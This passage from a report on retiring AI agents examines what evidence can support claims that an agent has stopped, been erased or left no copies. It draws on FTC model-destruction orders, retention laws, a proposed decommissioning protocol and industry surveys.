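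The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, a voluntary code from January 2025, applies to AI systems in general. Under it, an organisation that decommissions a model or system "shall involve Data Custodians" (the people or organisations responsible for the data) "and securely delete applicable data and configuration details". The government added this principle after a public consultation and planned to take the code to ETSI, a European standards body, as the basis for a global standard.

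The word "applicable" leaves the organisation to decide what it has to delete. The code recommends independent testers for security checks before a system goes into use, but makes no similar recommendation for deletion. Much earlier in the system's life, organisations have to keep a full inventory of their assets and how those assets depend on one another, which is the code's most useful requirement for a later erasure claim. The code also requires operators to log what the system and its users do, and recommends that they be able to restore a "known good state" after an attack. To erase an agent, someone would also have to delete any saved state that could restore it.

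In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what the operator must preserve, or when the system may run again.

Perez also describes a 2013 accident in which a parked oil train rolled into the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people, after firefighters had shut down the locomotive that supplied its air brakes. Regulators responded with rules for securing parked trains. An agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions, and Perez argues that a clean stop has to close each of them. Neither the Australian criterion nor the UK principle requires this.

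A technical standard could require more specific evidence, but the nearest proposal of 2026 includes no record of retirement or deletion. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) describes a chain of signed records that covers a model's training data, its weights, any compressed version, its deployment and each of its outputs. Each record contains a hash of the one before it. The closest thing to a retirement record is a notice that a signing key is no longer valid and that customers should reject any output signed with it.

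Sharif's document is an individual internet draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and its stated expiry date was 2 October 2026. If a provider adopted the scheme, the deployment record would identify exactly which weights an agent had used. An investigator who found a file could then use the hash to check whether it was the same model, but a hash can't show that a file is gone.

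### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has gone further than any of this guidance. Since 2021 it has required several companies to destroy models as well as the data used to train them. One of the first was Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever. According to Perez, the company trained a face-recognition model on its users' photos without proper consent, so deleting only the photos would have left it with the model it had collected them to build.

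The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts. The company had 90 days to delete face embeddings made without users' consent and to destroy what the order calls "Affected Work Product", meaning every model or algorithm that it had built even partly from the users' biometric information. For each deletion, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement "sworn under penalty of perjury, confirming such deletion or destruction".

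The definition is broad enough to include a later model trained partly on the same photos, but it is less clear whether it includes one trained only on the first model's answers.

The order also let Everalbum keep material that another law or a court required it to keep, such as evidence in a pending lawsuit. Its sworn statement then had to describe that material and name the specific obligation. Within 30 days of the obligation ending, Everalbum had to delete the material and swear that it had. A retirement attestation for an agent could sensibly handle exceptions in almost the same way.

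The statement needs very little content. The order doesn't require the company to count its models, describe how it destroyed them, list the places it searched or have an outsider check. An executive who knowingly signs a false statement risks prosecution, and the company risks civil penalties. These risks give the signer a strong reason to be honest but a weaker one to be thorough, because an executive who sincerely believes that no backup exists doesn't commit perjury by saying so.

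The order lets the FTC investigate further by demanding more sworn reports and records to inspect, which the company must produce within ten days, and by interviewing staff who agree to it. The company must also keep all the records needed to show that it complied. These powers make the statement more credible than a private company's announcement.

### Whether anyone tested the destruction

Everalbum's compliance report is public because a campaign group asked the FTC to publish it. The group had requested such reports for years, and the FTC agreed in this case, citing the public interest in the required deletions, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* (2021).

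The company had changed its name to Paravision by the time its chief executive signed the report on 5 May 2022. The report's one sentence on whether it carried out the deletions states that the company had "timely submitted written statements to the Commission confirming it deleted the data" that the order covered. Attached are signed forms from employees who had received a copy of the order, but no record of what the company deleted or how. The report also states that the technology Paravision sells was never trained on information from Ever's users. An outsider would find that hard to check, since nobody can prove from a model's weights which records its developer left out of training.

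Neither the order nor the report describes a test of the destruction. The FTC may have carried one out privately, but the only public evidence is the company's own statement.

Later cases follow the same pattern. In 2022 the FTC settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a diet app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission. The settlement, quoted in the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), uses the same words as the Everalbum order for the sworn statement about models. According to the FTC, a federal court approved the settlement on 3 March 2022.

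The FTC ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete photos and videos from its face-recognition system within 45 days, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them, and to confirm the deletion under oath. The order also bars Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years. This ban should be easier to enforce than the deletion, since an inspector can visit a shop. The FTC required outside assessments here too, but they cover Rite Aid's information-security programme. For the order as a whole, the chief executive sends a yearly certificate.

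Perez considers verification the main difficulty with deletion orders. A company can copy weights quickly, and further training can make a derived model hard to recognise. A regulator that supervises the company for years may learn enough to check its claims, but a court that issues a single deletion order may lack the access or expertise to do so.

A case from April 2026 depended even more on what the company chose to disclose. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that the dating site OkCupid gave three million user photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company, in 2014. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026 and did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. On 7 April, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data. Nine days later, it told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and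 had not shared the data with anyone else.

Reuters asked how many models Clarifai had deleted and how long it had used them, but the company didn't respond. Nearly twelve years had passed since it received the photos. Clarifai's statement that it had not shared the data is the closest any of these companies came to claiming that no copies remained, but it covered only the company's own conduct and couldn't rule out a theft that Clarifai had never noticed.

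*On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) finds it unclear how the FTC would treat a company ordered to delete a model it had released under an open licence. Copies held by third parties might increase the company's liability, but the order couldn't recall them.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, a US law on intimate images, has a similar limit. According to Perez, it gives a platform 48 hours after a valid request to remove an image and make reasonable efforts to find "known identical copies". The same standard would be too weak for an agent's memory, because a summary in new words isn't an identical copy.

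### Laws that require records to stay

The law may also prevent an operator from erasing an agent. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to log events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

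The invoice agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, since it only matches and pays suppliers' bills. But tax law usually requires a company to keep its invoices for years, and an auditor may want to see why the agent approved a payment.

A lawsuit can override a company's normal deletion schedule without warning. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as possible evidence in a copyright case. The order applied even to conversations that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally removes within 30 days. A user who deleted a conversation that June and relied on that policy would have been wrong about when it disappeared. The duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had the ones it had already set aside.

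In November 2025, Anthropic voluntarily committed to keeping the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included old models' value to researchers and to users attached to them, and uncertainty about whether models have interests of their own. Under this policy, the operator of an agent built on one of these models can't truthfully claim that the model is gone.

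A model kept this way can also return to service quickly. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both from everyone. Perez reports that one of them, Fable 5, was available worldwide again on 1 July, less than three weeks later.

### The right to erasure

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. *Online Algorithms with Limited Data Retention* (2024) lists similar laws in California and Virginia. It points out that organisations use data to make decisions and train models as well as storing it, so it isn't obvious what removing data should mean under these laws.

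This right conflicts with the retention duties less often than it might seem. It covers only personal data, which would include the invoice agent's note about a named clerk in a supplier's accounts department but normally not its notes about the supplier's freight charges. The GDPR also makes exceptions for data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. An organisation that erases someone's data generally has to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, which for this agent could include the company that runs the sub-agent.

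Suppose a supplier sues the manufacturer over a disputed freight charge just before the agent's retirement. The manufacturer has to keep the notes and logs that bear on the dispute. If all the notes depend on one encryption key, destroying that key would destroy evidence, so the manufacturer would first have to move the relevant records to a separate store with a different key. It could then erase the rest and sign a statement that names the records it kept and the lawsuit that requires them, much as the Everalbum order provides.

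### A protocol that preserves the record

Frimpong argues for keeping much of a retired system's history. His proposed AI Debris Decommissioning Protocol has 13 steps, numbered 0 to 12, and each lists the evidence an auditor should be able to see. Step 0 requires a signed decision to withdraw the system. Step 1, "freeze the decision footprint", preserves the system's outputs, decision logs, alerts and data snapshots. Later steps involve finding errors the system left in the organisation's records, giving people a way to challenge past decisions, and naming an officer responsible for whatever remains.

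The case for keeping a retired system and its records is strongest when the system has harmed people. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag childcare-benefit claims as possible fraud, and a parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Government reports in 2021 showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. If the authority had erased the system and its records when it stopped using them, the families would have found it much harder to prove what had happened. Amazon abandoned a hiring tool after the tool had learned to mark down women's applications, and Frimpong found no independent audit or published review of it. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the tool changed how Amazon's recruiters choose people.

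None of the 13 steps revokes the system's credentials or deletes its data, so completing the protocol wouldn't by itself support any of the three claims.

Frimpong also doubts that companies would adopt the protocol voluntarily, because they would have to produce "the evidence most likely to be used against them". A company that documented its own failures would be at a disadvantage to competitors that did not. Frimpong expects adoption mainly where a regulator or a large customer requires it, and recommends some legal protection for honest reports, as aviation has. Without that protection, the organisations that volunteered would tend to be those with the least to hide. The same would probably be true of voluntary retirement attestations.

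### How organisations retire agents now

The available evidence suggests that few organisations could support a thorough attestation. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) found that only 21 percent of surveyed organisations had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19 percent were highly confident that they retire them fully. More organisations clearly documented an agent's purpose at the beginning of its life (59 percent) or reviewed agents' permissions (about 68 percent).

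The survey also found that 82 percent had discovered agents they didn't know about in the past year, most often in internal automation systems and on platforms for language models. Yet 68 percent were highly confident that they could see which agents they had. If both figures cover all respondents, at least half were highly confident despite having discovered unknown agents. A signer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that a list of agents is complete.

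The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that 418 IT and security professionals answered the survey online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for managing the identities of agents and other programs, commissioned the survey and benefits from alarming results. Respondents reported on their own organisations, and nobody checked their answers. In its press release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) said the 82 percent had unknown agents running now, which is a stronger claim than saying they had discovered some during the year. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but security staff seem more likely to overstate than understate how well their employers retire agents.

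According to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68 percent of organisations can't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. In such an organisation, a log with no entries under the agent's name would be poor evidence that it had stopped, because the agent might have been working under an employee's account.

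Specialists disagree about how much of a retired agent should remain. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the services company Concentrix recommends reviewing the agent's last 60 days of activity and then deactivating it without fully removing it. He also recommends archiving its prompts, context and guardrails in case the company needs the agent again. Will Pocknell of the technology company Insight instead describes cleaning up every artifact, almost "as if the agent never existed".

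Bourgault's recommendation makes it possible to recover from a bad decision and is compatible with a no-action claim, but it leaves an archive from which anyone with access could rebuild the agent. Pocknell's aims at erasure. A manufacturer could follow both by keeping the archive for a fixed period, deleting it, and only then signing the erasure claim.

They agree more closely about credentials. Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket recommends giving each agent its own key, so that an operator can revoke one without disturbing the others. Pocknell adds that the operator should also remove any setting that makes one cloud service trust tokens from another, because a token from the second service might otherwise still open an account at the first.

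Memory software gives operators little help in gathering evidence of deletion. Ding and colleagues found that research on long-lived agents focuses more on accumulating and retrieving state than on giving it up. Their pilot evaluation illustrates that current memory tools don't give operators some of the information they need to govern what an agent stores. Ohrimenko's demonstrations with three commercial chatbots showed similar gaps in consumer assistants.

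### Documents and the claims they support

Each document in the table is assumed to be genuine and its signer honest. For comparison, the table includes Zhu and Wang's quiescence certificate and the device certificate from NIST's guidelines.

| Document | Who signs or checks | No-action claim | Erasure claim | No-copy claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of meeting the Australian criterion | The agency itself | Partly: its own processes have stopped | Partly: the agent's own data and memory | No support |
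| Record of following the UK code's disposal principle | The organisation, with its data custodians | No support | Partly: the data it judged applicable | No support |
| Sworn statement in the Everalbum case | The company, under penalty of perjury; the regulator may investigate | No direct support | Testimony about the models and data it found | No support |
| Clarifai's statements | The company | No support | Testimony about the photos and models | Only its word that it had not shared the data |
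| Sharif's proposed signed records | The model's provider | No support | None, but they identify the weights to look for | No support |
| NIST's sanitisation certificate | The person who sanitised the device | No support | Good support for one device | No support |
| Quiescence certificate | An independent verifier | Strong support, except for actions already accepted | No support | No support |
| Completed AI Debris protocol | A named officer, for an auditor | None, but its logs help to trace tasks | Evidence against: it preserves outputs and data | Evidence against |
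| Litigation hold | A court or the company's lawyers | No support | Evidence against, for the records it covers | Evidence against |
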